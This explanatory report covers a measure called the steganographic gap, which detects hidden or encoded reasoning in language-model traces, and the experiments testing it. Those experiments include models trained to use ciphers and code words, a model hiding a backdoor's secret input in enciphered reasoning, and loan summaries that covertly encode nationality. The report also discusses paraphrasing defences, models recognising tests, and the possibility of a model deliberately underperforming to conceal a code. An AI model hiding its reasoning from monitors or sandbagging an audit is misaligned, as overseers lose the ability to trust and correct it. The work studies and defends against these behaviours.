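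A language model's reasoning trace is the text it writes while working towards an answer. People and other models can read the trace to monitor what the model is doing, but hidden content could defeat this check. Investigators have neither a formula for innocent traces nor a supply of samples known to be innocent. They can easily collect traces, but they would have to know which ones contain nothing hidden, which is what they are trying to find out. Anwar and colleagues therefore call the classical approach circular in this setting.

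A model determines the distribution of its own traces, whereas the distribution of innocent messages in an ordinary communication channel can be fixed from outside. Normal reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so one model's innocent traces might be a poor reference for another's. Investigators often ask a second model whether a trace looks suspicious or illegible, which can mislead them because strange wording can be a harmless result of training and hidden content can look ordinary.

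Anwar and colleagues also object that the classical framework assumes someone modifies an innocent message. This is a fair criticism of detectors that look for traces of modification, but it does not apply to the scheme above, in which the prisoner selects an innocent message and leaves it unchanged.

### Measuring information by any utility

Anwar and colleagues propose an alternative that starts from the purpose of hiding a message. An escape plan is useful only if it changes what a prisoner does. An Auditor, who takes the warden's role, can therefore study how a message affects its readers' decisions, even if the message looks innocent.

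This requires a measure of how much a message improves a decision. Let a decoder d give a response, which may be a probability forecast, an answer or an action. A utility u(y, c) scores the response c when the correct answer is y. The best expected utility that family V can reach with the existing information X, and then with the message Z as well, is

U<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) = sup<sub>d∈V</sub> E[u(Y, d(X))]

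U<sub>V</sub>(Y|X,Z) = sup<sub>d∈V</sub> E[u(Y, d(X,Z))]

Generalised V-information is the improvement:

I<sub>V</sub><sup>u</sup>(Z→Y|X) = U<sub>V</sub>(Y|X,Z) − U<sub>V</sub>(Y|X)

If the response is a forecast and the utility is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, the measure is ordinary conditional V-information. If the utility is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the measure is the increase in accuracy. Anwar and colleagues prefer accuracy for language models because log-probabilities are hard to compare between models and partly reflect differences in style.

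Optional ignorance now applies to responses instead of forecasts. The earlier proofs still work with this change, so a message never has negative value, and a message independent of the target has zero value.

The choice of utility can determine whether a message counts as informative at all. The harbour report, for example, doesn't improve the accuracy of a yes-or-no prediction, for the same reason that it didn't help the harbour master when both mistakes were equally bad.

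### The Receiver, the Sentinel and the gap

The measure involves four parties. A Sender writes the message Z, and a Receiver may know how to decode hidden content in it. A Sentinel is a trusted decoder with similar ability to the Receiver that doesn't know the code. The Auditor gives the Receiver and the Sentinel the same task, made up of starting information X, a question with a known answer Y, and a utility for scoring responses. Both attempt the task with and without the message.

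The task can differ from the one the Sender wrote the message for. For example, a model may write a reasoning trace while solving a programming problem, and the Auditor may ask whether the trace reveals how to bypass certain checks. The Sender and the Receiver of a reasoning trace are usually the same model, which writes the trace and then uses it.

Let I<sub>rec</sub> and I<sub>sen</sub> be the generalised V-information in the message for the Receiver's family and the Sentinel's family. The steganographic gap is

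Δ = I<sub>rec</sub> − I<sub>sen</sub>

The normalised gap divides this by the Receiver's usable information:

Δ/I<sub>rec</sub> = 1 − I<sub>sen</sub>/I<sub>rec</sub>

Anwar and colleagues define a message as steganographic, for the chosen task and decoders, if the gap is positive.

Suppose the auditing question has two equally likely answers, so both readers are right 50% of the time without the trace. With the trace, the Receiver is always right and the Sentinel is right 60% of the time. The accuracies give

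I<sub>rec</sub> = 100 − 50 = 50 percentage points

I<sub>sen</sub> = 60 − 50 = 10 percentage points

Δ = 50 − 10 = 40 percentage points

The normalised gap is 40/50 = 0.8, so 80% of the information that the Receiver can use is unavailable to the Sentinel. A Sentinel would produce these figures if it could read the answer in a fifth of the traces and had to guess in the rest, since it would be right in 20% + 40% = 60% of cases.

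Subtracting each reader's baseline separates the value of the message from the reader's general ability. If the trace raised the Receiver's accuracy from 70% to 80% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap would be zero, even though the Receiver is 20 points more accurate both with and without the trace. The subtraction doesn't remove every effect of ability, because a stronger reader may have less left to learn, as in the example of the students with the hint.

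The normalised gap has no lower limit, but it can't exceed 1 because the Sentinel's usable information is never negative. If a message adds 5 points for the Receiver and 15 for the Sentinel, the normalised gap is −2. It is undefined if the Receiver gains nothing.

Dividing by I<sub>rec</sub> removes the units, but the result still depends on the utility. If the Sentinel in the example above knows which traces it can read, it gains 0.2 bits measured by log loss and the Receiver gains 1 bit, so the normalised gap is again 0.8. If the Sentinel instead gets a faint clue from every trace and can never be more than 60% confident, it gains 0.03 bits. The normalised gap is then 0.97, although the Sentinel is as accurate as before.

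The Auditor should also limit the Sentinel's family to decoders that a trusted reader could adopt without being told the code, such as those obtained by giving one language model a limited set of prompts. If the Sender keeps using one code, a broader family, such as all neural networks of a certain size, may include a decoder with that code built in, and the gap may vanish.

### The classical theory as a special case

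Anwar and colleagues proved that their measure reproduces the classical measure when the auditing task is to tell hidden-message texts from innocent ones. The Auditor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to draw a text from the innocent distribution P₀ or the hidden-message distribution P₁. Each reader must say which distribution the text came from, and the utility is the reader's accuracy. Without seeing the text, either reader is right half the time.

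Assume that the Receiver always recognises a text with hidden content. Its accuracy rises from 1/2 to 1, so I<sub>rec</sub> is 1/2.

The Sentinel doesn't know the code, but assume that it may use any rule based on the text. Its best rule is to choose whichever distribution gives the text z the higher probability. This rule is right with probability

½ Σ max(P₀(z), P₁(z))

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them. The probabilities in each distribution add up to 1, so the Sentinel's accuracy is

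½ + ¼ Σ |P₀(z) − P₁(z)| = ½ + ½ TV

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It equals ½ Σ |P₀(z) − P₁(z)|. The Sentinel therefore gains ½ TV, and the normalised gap is

1 − (½ TV)/(½) = 1 − TV

In the letters example, innocent letters end in "Yours" with probability 0.5 and letters with unencrypted hidden bits do so with probability 0.9, so TV is 0.4. A Sentinel that suspects every letter ending in "Yours" is right 70% of the time. It gains 0.2 over chance and a perfect Receiver gains 0.5, so the normalised gap is 0.6.

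| Scheme | Total variation distance | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden messages have the same distribution as innocent ones | 0 | 1 |
| Letters with unencrypted hidden bits | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| No message could come from both distributions | 1 | 0 |

Cachin's ε also sets a minimum for the gap. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(ε/2) when ε is in nats, so the normalised gap is at least 1 − √(ε/2). A scheme with ε = 0.02 has a normalised gap of at least 0.9.

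### What the result assumes

The Receiver's perfect accuracy is a strong assumption, because the key is not always enough to tell whether a text contains a message. If a prisoner hides one random bit with a one-time pad, his partner can't tell which letters contain a message, because decrypting the ending of an innocent letter also gives a random bit. If every hidden message instead begins with 20 agreed bits, an innocent letter will decrypt to those bits only about once in a million times, and the assumption is nearly true.

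The Receiver must also have something besides the text that the Sentinel lacks, such as a key that changes from one text to the next. If a fixed rule could recognise every hidden message from the text alone, the Sentinel could use it too. The Sentinel would then also be perfect, TV would be 1 and the gap would be zero. In the proof by Anwar and colleagues, the Receiver knows the encoding scheme, but the listed inputs to its decoder don't include a changing key.

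The equality also depends on the fair coin. If only one letter in ten contains a hidden bit, both readers can reach 90% accuracy by always answering "innocent". Even a letter ending in "Yours" is five times as likely to be innocent as not, so reading it doesn't improve the Sentinel's accuracy. The normalised gap rises from 0.6 to 1, although the two distributions haven't changed.

Finally, the Sentinel in the proof has unlimited computing power and knows both distributions. A real Sentinel gains at most ½ TV, so with the other assumptions unchanged, the normalised gap is at least 1 − TV. In the scheme that Hopper and colleagues analyse, an unlimited Sentinel might detect the hidden messages, but a feasible one gains almost nothing, so the normalised gap for the feasible Sentinel is close to 1 if the Receiver can recognise the messages.

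This special case still needs a reference distribution, because the Auditor has to supply texts that are certainly innocent. The new approach avoids this need only when the auditing question is about something else, such as the answer to a problem or the location of a fault in a program.

### When the method applies

Anwar and colleagues give three conditions for using the gap:

1. The Auditor can intercept the message and replay it, so that the Receiver and the Sentinel can each read it separately.
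2. The Auditor can score the readers' responses in a controlled setting, without dangerous or irreversible effects.
3. Any hidden content affects those responses within the period of the test.

Reasoning traces usually meet the first two conditions. An Auditor can give the same trace to many models and run any resulting program or action in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The third condition depends more on what the trace contains. Hidden help with the current problem should affect the next answer, but a hidden instruction to act next month may have no effect until the test is over. The gap would then be zero, even if the Receiver understood the instruction.

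### What the Auditor must supply

Each approach requires a definition of what counts as hidden. In the classical approach, the Auditor needs the distribution of innocent messages, or at least reliable samples from it. To measure the steganographic gap, the Auditor needs a question with known answers, access to the Receiver and a suitable Sentinel. The gap may vary with the choice of Sentinel, and a weak Sentinel may produce a gap even when nobody has hidden anything.

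Anwar and colleagues suggest that people, or models with a similar level of understanding, could serve as a fixed Sentinel. A trace would then be steganographic if it contained information that was relevant to a decision but that people couldn't use. This would make results easier to compare, but the Auditor would have to measure what people can extract, and measuring that was the main difficulty in the Etsy study.

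The two approaches can also give different results for the same message. A perfectly secure message is undetectable from its text, but it can still produce a gap if it helps the Receiver with the auditing task. A watermark can be detectable without producing a gap. For example, a company may make its language model choose words in a subtle statistical pattern that identifies the model as the author. A classical detector could find the pattern by comparing the text with unmarked text. But if the auditing task is a mathematics problem, knowing who wrote the text doesn't help a Receiver that can read the watermark. The gap is then zero if the Sentinel can use the rest of the text equally well.

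The gap between the two readers therefore depends on how useful the hidden content is, not how much of it there is. One hidden bit can produce the largest possible gap if it settles a yes-or-no question, while thousands of irrelevant bits produce no gap. In the classical approach, by contrast, a short hidden message is generally harder to detect than a long one because it disturbs the distribution less.

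Anwar and colleagues consider this an advantage for safety, because the measure is most sensitive to content that affects the decisions an Auditor cares about. But a gap of zero therefore applies only to the question the Auditor asked. If the question were which company's model wrote the text, a Receiver that can read the watermark would do better, and the same text would have a positive gap.

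## What have experiments with the steganographic gap found?

Anwar and colleagues tested the steganographic gap on hidden content they had planted, because current language models have only a limited ability to hide their reasoning. This meant they knew in advance which reader should understand a trace and could check the gap against that knowledge. In several experiments, the auditing task was the problem the model had been solving when it wrote the trace. The utility was accuracy. The readers had to answer without any reasoning of their own, unless the researchers were testing the effect of extra computation.

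### Enciphering part of a trace

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote reasoning traces for school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and puzzles about a coin that someone repeatedly flips or leaves alone. The researchers chose these tasks because traces help models a great deal with them. If traces didn't help, the Receiver would gain nothing from them and there would be no gap to measure.

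The Receiver was the same model reading its own trace. The Sentinel was a second copy of the model. Before giving it the trace, the researchers applied a simple cipher to each word with a certain probability. This simulates a Receiver that can decode the cipher perfectly and a Sentinel without the key.

The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0, when no words were in cipher, to 1, when all of them were. It had to be 0 with no cipher because the two copies were then reading the same text. A gap of 1 means that a fully enciphered trace was useless to the Sentinel. A person could decode this cipher with pencil and paper, but the Sentinel had to answer without working through it first. The same trace might have produced a much smaller gap for a reader with more time.

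With a weaker Sentinel of 3 billion parameters, the gap was negative when only a few words were in cipher, because the weaker model had more to gain from a mostly readable trace.

### Models trained to use code words

Next, Anwar and colleagues trained models to write the reasoning themselves in a form that others might not understand. All the models solved the coin puzzles. One learned to use two code words, one for each side of the coin. Another learned four, two for each side, including the first model's two. A third used no code. The researchers then paired the models as Receiver and Sentinel. The gains below are in percentage points of accuracy, and the two approximate ones follow from the other figures in their rows.

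| Receiver | Sentinel | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four code words | No code words | 52 | About 4 | 0.92 |
| Two code words | No code words | 50 | About 15 | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 52 | 37 | 0.29 |
| No code words | No code words | 35 | 34 | 0.01 |

The Sentinel met two unfamiliar words in both the second and third rows, yet the gaps were 0.70 and 0.29. Anwar and colleagues conclude that an Auditor has to measure what a Sentinel can extract and can't infer it from how much of the code the Sentinel knows. But part of the difference may simply be that the Sentinel already knew half of the vocabulary in the third row. If it could read the coin's state at any point in the trace, it could get the later flips from the puzzle itself.

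The gains of 52 points are slightly larger than the best decoder in a family could show. On a question with two possible answers, a decoder that always gives the more common one is right at least half the time, so a message can add at most 50 points to the best decoder's accuracy. The Receiver must have scored a little below 50% without the trace. The error is small here, but it shows that prompting a model doesn't always get its best performance.

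### Looking for a secret in a programmer's reasoning

A more realistic test used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model had to solve a programming problem while adding a backdoor, a hidden feature that activates when the program receives a particular secret input. The researchers had trained versions of the model on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in cipher. The auditing task was to recover the secret input from the trace, and the researchers excluded every trace that stated it openly.

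The gap widened steadily with training, whichever model served as the Sentinel. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, although GPT-5 is newer and more capable. Anwar and colleagues suggest this may be because a Sentinel from the Receiver's own family has similar tendencies that help it read the cipher, or because the newer models have stricter safeguards. A model that refuses to extract a secret connected with a backdoor gains nothing from the trace, so its refusal counts as an inability to read it.

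### The same trace under two auditing tasks

To test how much the gap depends on the auditing task, Anwar and colleagues took traces from the mathematics and multiple-choice problems and edited some by inserting statements in which the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. They then enciphered the words but left the digits unchanged.

The gap stayed close to zero when the task was to answer the original problem, however many words were in cipher, because the numbers were enough to find the answer. But it rose sharply as more words were enciphered when the task was to detect whether the trace contained one of the inserted statements. An Auditor who asked only about the original problem would therefore have missed that the traces concealed the model's apparent awareness of being tested.

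In the first experiment, the researchers had avoided this effect by writing numbers out as words before applying the cipher. The smooth rise from 0 to 1 therefore also depended on the answer not being readable in any other way.

### Closing the gap

If the gap measures what the Sentinel can't read, helping the Sentinel read more should reduce the gap. Anwar and colleagues tested this in two ways with the coin puzzles.

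They first gave the Sentinel more computation by making it reason about the trace for at least a set length before answering. The gap shrank as this length increased, for Sentinels of both 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. The Sentinels could have improved just by solving the puzzles themselves, so they used another model to check the Sentinels' reasoning. The Sentinels worked out the meaning of the two code words more often when they reasoned for longer, which is good evidence that the gap shrank because they had broken the code.

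The second method was to rewrite the trace. A paraphrase can close the gap by making the trace clearer to the Sentinel or useless to the Receiver, but an Auditor who wants to know what a model is thinking needs a clearer trace. The researchers trained a small model to paraphrase traces that used all four code words. They rewarded it for reducing the gap and penalised it when the Receiver's answer changed. Its paraphrases almost eliminated the gap by raising the Sentinel's gain, while the Receiver's gain stayed about the same. A second paraphraser, trained without the reward for reducing the gap, did not make the traces much more useful to the Sentinel.

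The successful paraphraser had in effect become a translator, but it was trained on traces in one known code, with a Receiver available that could decode them. The result doesn't show that it could translate a code it wasn't trained on.

### Summaries that signal through tone

A measure of hidden content should also stay at zero when everyone can read the signal. To test this, Anwar and colleagues adapted an experiment by Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors in which a model summarises a loan application and then predicts the lender's decision from its own summary. In the data, the applicant's nationality determined the decision, but comparing only income and expenses would give the right answer 70% of the time.

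The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write favourable summaries for applicants of one nationality and unfavourable ones for the other, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. After training, the model predicted about 90% of decisions correctly, so its summaries must have conveyed information beyond the applicants' finances. The trained model served as the Receiver and the original as the Sentinel. Both also received the application with the nationality removed.

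With the summary, both readers predicted 88% of the decisions correctly. The Receiver gained 11 points, and the normalised gap of −1 means the Sentinel gained about 22. Without the summary, the Receiver's accuracy must have been about 77% and the Sentinel's about 66%. The two read the tone equally well, and the gap was negative only because the Sentinel started from a lower baseline. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the summaries used an encoding but were not steganographic, since any capable model can recognise a favourable tone.

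They also asked both readers to identify the applicant's nationality. Neither gained anything from the summary, and their accuracies were 44% and 46%. The researchers report a normalised gap of zero, although the ratio is strictly undefined here. They take the result as a sign that a model may be able to write a signal it can't read back. But the result is weak evidence that the summaries concealed nationality. Nationality determined the decision in these data, so a reader that can predict 88% of decisions could name the nationality just as often if it were told which group the lender favoured.

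The signal may become private with more training. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in the original experiment also signalled through tone at first, but after much more training it switched to a private encoding that the untrained model read less well. Their own training did not reach that stage.

### Paraphrasing a trace and training on it

The main alternative to the steganographic gap removes the need for a second reader. Fabien Roger described it on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025, and Anthropic used it to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. By that spring, Anwar and colleagues knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly reported an evaluation meant to rule out encoded reasoning. The test looks for encodings that a model has picked up during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which it receives rewards for good answers. It has four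 steps:

1. Collect traces in which the trained model reached the correct answer.
2. Have another model paraphrase them, so that the reasoning stays the same but any code is lost.
3. Take two copies of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and train one on the original traces and the other on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

If the copy trained on paraphrases does as well as the original model, the original's performance did not depend on anything the paraphrasing removed. If the copy does worse, the traces may have contained something useful beyond their ordinary meaning.

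The test is attractive because it measures performance on the task the model was trained for, so an investigator doesn't have to find a Sentinel of suitable ability or guess what the hidden content might be about. It also doesn't require traces known to be innocent. And it focuses on encodings that the model needs for its results, and those encodings would leave a monitor worst informed about how the model reached an answer.

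Roger acknowledged that both the paraphrasing and the training can distort the comparison. The two copies may perform equally well even when the text contains a hidden signal, either because the signal survives the paraphrase and both learn from it, or because neither learns to use it from a limited number of examples. The second copy may also do worse when nothing is hidden, because the paraphraser dropped a legitimate step of the reasoning or produced text that is harder to learn from.

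### Six encodings compared

Anwar and colleagues tested the paraphrasing step on six encodings, again using loan applications in which nationality determined the decision. Two encodings marked the applicant's nationality in the formatting of the summary, two in its wording or grammar, and two in its meaning. For each encoding, they trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write the summaries and to predict decisions from them. All six models learned to predict the decisions with 100% accuracy, compared with the roughly 70% that a reader relying on the finances could expect.

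The same base model then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries for each encoding under two sets of instructions. One set, adapted from Roger's, was to standardise the style while keeping every detail. The other was to preserve the meaning but disrupt anything that might carry a hidden signal.

To measure the gap, the researchers trained a Sentinel on 1,500 ordinary summaries with no encoding. It correctly predicted 68% of decisions from new summaries of the same kind. Both readers saw only the summary, so they had the same baseline, and the gap is the difference between their accuracies. Some gaps in the table are off by a point because of rounding.

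| Encoding | Receiver after a light paraphrase | Receiver after a thorough paraphrase | Sentinel, original summary | Gap, original summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first | 100% | 61% | 48% | 52 points |
| Formatting, second | 96% | 74% | 66% | 34 points |
| Wording, first | 84% | 38% | 73% | 28 points |
| Wording, second | 50% | 52% | 74% | 27 points |
| Meaning, first | 100% | 95% | 52% | 48 points |
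| Meaning, second | 100% | 100% | 72% | 28 points |

The light paraphrase fully removed only one of the six encodings. The thorough paraphrase disrupted all four that used formatting or wording, but the two that used meaning survived. This is expected, because a paraphrase that preserves a text's meaning also preserves any signal in that meaning. The gap, by contrast, was positive for all six encodings before any paraphrasing.

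The thorough paraphrase also damaged the summaries. A model compared samples of the originals with their paraphrases and judged that the light version had preserved the content in 97% of cases and the thorough version in 84%. One paraphrase changed annual expenses to monthly expenses but kept the same figure, which multiplied the expenses by twelve. Others replaced exact sums with vague phrases. On summaries without any encoding, the thorough paraphrase reduced the Sentinel's accuracy only from 69% to 66% overall, but from 67% to 59% for applications that the lender had rejected, because the lost details often counted against the applicant.

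These results bear out Roger's warning that either outcome of the paraphrase test is hard to interpret.

The comparison is incomplete because Anwar and colleagues did not carry out the training step. They showed the paraphrases to models that already knew the code, and inferred that a new model trained on the paraphrases would have access to the same signal. This inference is reasonable where the Receiver's accuracy stayed at 100%, though a new model would still have to learn the code. Detecting steganography with the gap was also easier than it would be in a real audit, because the researchers knew that the Receiver understood the code and which question the code would help to answer.

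Two of the six gaps need correcting or explaining. One is the gap for the first formatting encoding, where the Sentinel was right only 48% of the time. The summaries were longer and more cautious than those it had trained on, which led it to approve applications regardless of the finances. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, which reduces the gap from 52 points to about 35.

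Rewriting did not help with the first meaning-based encoding. Those summaries included invented doubts about some applicants, which misled the Sentinel, but the Receiver had learned to interpret them. Anwar and colleagues noticed this only afterwards, and argue that the 48-point gap is therefore real.

The second encoding in meaning presented the same facts in a favourable or unfavourable light, much like the tone in the earlier loan experiment. That experiment found no positive gap, while this one found a gap of 28 points. The difference may be due to the readers. The earlier Sentinel was a general model answering from a prompt, whereas this one was trained on ordinary summaries, from which it learned to judge by the finances. A Sentinel that used tone might have closed much of the gap.

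The researchers also measured the gap after paraphrasing, to check whether a paraphraser had worked. The gap barely changed for the two encodings in meaning, staying between 42 and 48 points for one and between 28 and 30 for the other. For the wording encodings, it fell to −32 and −21 points after the thorough paraphrase. These values are negative because the Receiver was fixed. The model had learned to rely on the code and kept doing so after the paraphrase scrambled it, although it could have reached about 70% using the finances alone.

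Anwar and colleagues add that they planted all six encodings through direct training, and that each carried one clean signal. A code that emerged on its own during reinforcement learning might be noisier and easier to destroy by paraphrasing. A loan summary also leaves more choice about what to include than a mathematical proof does. The results show that paraphrasing can fail to remove a code, but not how often it would fail.

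### Encoded reasoning in current models

None of these experiments measured a code that a model had developed during ordinary training, though there have been possible signs of one. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and co-authors published reasoning traces in which OpenAI's o3 model used words in strange ways. Anwar and colleagues consider it unclear whether this was an attempt at encoded reasoning or a harmless habit.

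More recent evidence suggests that disguised reasoning is difficult for models. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes steganographic reasoning from two simpler abilities. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has in an innocent text. In encoded reasoning, it works through a problem in a form that others can't read, without trying to make the text look innocent. Steganographic reasoning combines the two: the model works through one problem in a text that appears to be about another. By these definitions, the ciphers and code words that Anwar and colleagues used are encoded reasoning, which the steganographic gap does not distinguish from steganographic reasoning.

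Schulz and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a model in public use. They tried to produce it by giving models examples in a prompt, by reinforcement learning and by training them directly on worked examples. Models learned messaging and encoded reasoning by all three methods. On most tasks they learned steganographic reasoning only when trained on worked examples, and even then it took at least twice as much training as messaging. Several models never learned it on some tasks.

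When models failed, they typically recorded the first few steps of the hidden problem correctly, then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those steps internally and merely wrote them down, without using the hidden text to continue the calculation. Another reader could still learn from that text.

However, some models did learn steganographic reasoning by each of the three methods when the visible task was especially convenient for hiding information. Schulz and colleagues also note that where only some models succeeded, they were the more capable ones. They tested the most advanced models only with prompts, the weakest of the three methods, so stronger training might reveal more ability. Their findings are therefore less reassuring about later models than about the ones they tested.

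Hiding reasoning also requires a model to control what it writes in its trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, describes this control as low across leading models, which it says is good for monitoring. But by September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, ranked Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling its reasoning text and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. These results concern what the model can do. When Anthropic monitored the model in use, it found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight.

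Newer models also recognise tests more often, and a Receiver that recognises a test could hide a code from an Auditor by deliberately doing badly. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the company gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

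Researchers are still looking for ways to test directly for a model's ability to reason steganographically. In December 2026, Shiromani and three co-authors proposed detecting it from how training on one task affects a model's performance on another (*Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*).

Applying the steganographic gap to current models also requires access to their original traces, which developers increasingly guard. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes protecting exact reasoning traces as important for cybersecurity, since others can extract a model's abilities by training on its output. An outside Auditor would therefore probably need the developer's cooperation to show the same trace to a Receiver and a Sentinel.

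## When does a gap between two readers show that something was hidden?

In the experiments with planted codes, the researchers knew which traces had hidden content before they measured the gap. In a real audit, the Auditor has only the measured gap and must infer from it whether anything was hidden. This is difficult because the gap can be positive when nobody hid anything, and zero or negative when somebody did.

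### A gap with nothing hidden

Anwar and colleagues give an example of a gap that arises without any code. A fair coin decides whether the target Y is 0 or 1, and the message Z is Y plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The best rule for guessing Y is to answer 1 if Z is above ½ and 0 otherwise. This rule fails only when the noise pushes Z to the wrong side of ½, so its accuracy is 69%.

Suppose the Receiver can use this rule, but the Sentinel can't set a threshold and always answers 1. The Sentinel is right 50% of the time, and so is either reader without the message. The gains are

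I<sub>rec</sub> = 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points

I<sub>sen</sub> = 50 − 50 = 0 percentage points

The gap is 19 points and the normalised gap is 1. A perfectly secure scheme also has a normalised gap of 1 when the task is to detect hidden messages. The normalised gap alone therefore doesn't show whether the concealment is perfect or the Sentinel can't compare a reading with ½.

Milder weaknesses in the Sentinel give smaller gaps. If it can use a threshold, but only one badly placed at 1.5, it is right 62% of the time and the normalised gap is 0.37.

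Anwar and colleagues don't consider this a fault in the measure. They argue that the gap correctly shows that the Sentinel is unsuitable. But an Auditor can draw that conclusion only after ruling out hidden content.

To rule out this kind of error, their proofs assume that the two readers have matched ability. Divide the trace into a public part, Z₀, and a hidden part that only a reader with the key can use. The readers must do equally well with any information that depends on neither the key nor the hidden content. The Sentinel's best score with the whole trace is then the same as the Receiver's best score with the public part, and the gap becomes

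Δ = U<sub>rec</sub>(Y|X,Z) − U<sub>rec</sub>(Y|X,Z₀)

This is what the hidden part adds for the Receiver, so a positive gap proves that the trace contains something the Sentinel can't use.

An Auditor can check part of the assumption by comparing how the readers score without the trace. Checking the rest would require traces known to contain nothing hidden, which the steganographic gap was meant to make unnecessary.

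### Do stronger Sentinels settle the question?

Anwar and colleagues propose repeating the comparison with several Sentinels of different abilities. If the gap persists with capable Sentinels, hidden content becomes a better explanation than a weak reader. This works for the noisy reading, because the gap disappears with any Sentinel that can set a threshold at ½.

The check assumes that a more capable model is also better at reading the trace. This was not true in the backdoor experiment, where the readers had to recover a secret input from enciphered reasoning. The table gives results for two versions of the Receiver, trained on 5,000 and 6,000 examples. Gains are in percentage points.

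| Reader | Gain, 5,000 examples | Normalised gap | Gain, 6,000 examples | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 86.7 | – | 23.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7 | 0.10 | 18.8 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.3 | 0.21 | 16.5 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.0 | 0.55 | 15.3 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 30.3 | 0.65 | 0 | 1.00 |

GPT-5 often returned nothing when it received enciphered text. This happened even when the prompt described the task as decoding, so the researchers suspect that the model's safeguards were the cause.

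On the second version, the older GPT-4.1 gained most of what the Receiver did, without the key. An Auditor who tried only GPT-5-mini and then GPT-5 would have seen the normalised gap rise from 0.35 to 1.00, and might have concluded that no model without the key could read the cipher. A safer method is to treat all the Sentinels as one family and use the highest accuracy any of them reaches with the trace and the highest without it. For the first version, GPT-4.1 was the most accurate Sentinel in both conditions, so the family's normalised gap would be 0.10.

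The normalised gap can also rise while the hidden content becomes less useful. With GPT-5 as the Sentinel, the normalised gap rose from 0.65 to 1.00 between the two versions, but the raw gap fell from 56 to 24 percentage points because the Receiver recovered the secret far less often.

A gap that closes when a stronger Sentinel is used is ambiguous too. The stronger model may have understood an honest but difficult text, or it may have broken a code, as Sentinels did in the coin puzzles when they had longer to reason. If the Receiver is the most capable model available, there may be no stronger Sentinel to try. A copy of the Receiver would match its ability but might know the code.

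A gap that persists with capable Sentinels also doesn't prove that anyone intended to hide something. A model might develop a private shorthand in training because it is efficient. The Sentinel would then miss real information, which would matter to anyone relying on the trace for oversight, but we couldn't tell from the gap why the model wrote that way.

### Why a weaker Sentinel can produce a negative gap

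A weak Sentinel can also cause the Auditor to miss a code. In their first cipher experiment, Anwar and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter Receiver with a 3-billion-parameter Sentinel. The table shows each reader's accuracy, in percent, without and then with the trace.

| Problems | Words in cipher | Receiver | Sentinel | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | None | 32.3 → 91.2 | 14.8 → 92.7 | −19.1 |
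| School mathematics | A quarter | 32.2 → 90.4 | 14.9 → 75.6 | −2.5 |
| School mathematics | Half | 32.3 → 91.0 | 14.9 → 49.0 | 24.6 |
| Multiple choice | None | 43.7 → 70.6 | 30.3 → 62.4 | −5.3 |
| Coin puzzles | None | 51.4 → 100 | 51.1 → 97.5 | 2.2 |

With a plain trace, the small Sentinel was 1.5 points more accurate than the Receiver on the mathematics problems, but without the trace the Receiver led by 17.5 points. The gap is the Receiver's lead with the trace minus its lead without it, which is −19 points here. Nearly all of that negative gap comes from the Sentinel's low accuracy without the trace.

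With a quarter of the words in cipher, the Sentinel's accuracy with the trace fell by 17 points, so the cipher hid a good deal from the Sentinel. But the Receiver's lead was 14.8 points with the trace and 17.3 without it, so the gap was still negative and an Auditor would have missed the cipher. When the Sentinel was the same size as the Receiver, the same proportion of cipher gave a gap of 5.2 points.

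An Auditor who had the plain traces for comparison could see that the cipher had raised the small Sentinel's gap by 16.6 points, but a real audit would have no plain version.

In the coin puzzles, both readers had to guess when they couldn't see the trace, so their baselines were almost equal, and the gap was never negative. The small Sentinel made a few mistakes even with plain traces, which produced a small positive gap even though nothing was hidden. The same model can therefore make the gap too low on one task and too high on another.

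These results also show that matching the readers' ability has to include matching their baselines. The published formula for the assumption compares only readers who already have the public part of the trace. The small Sentinel nearly satisfies that formula on the mathematics problems, yet its gap is −19 points.

### The best decoder and the one that was tested

The definition of the gap uses the best decoder in each family, but a test measures whatever decoders its prompts produce. A poor prompt may draw out less than a model can do, which is called elicitation error. The gap depends on four accuracies, and the effect of an underestimate depends on which one it affects:

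| Underestimated accuracy | Measured gap |
|---|---|
| Receiver with the trace | Too low |
| Receiver without the trace | Too high |
| Sentinel with the trace | Too high |
| Sentinel without the trace | Too low |

In most of the cipher tests, the researchers collected five traces for each question and ten answers for each trace. Repetition reduces random error, but it doesn't improve a poor prompt. In the loan experiment, for example, the Sentinel's accuracy on one formatting code rose from 47.8% to 65.2% when it restated the summaries in its own style, so elicitation error had caused about a third of the measured gap.

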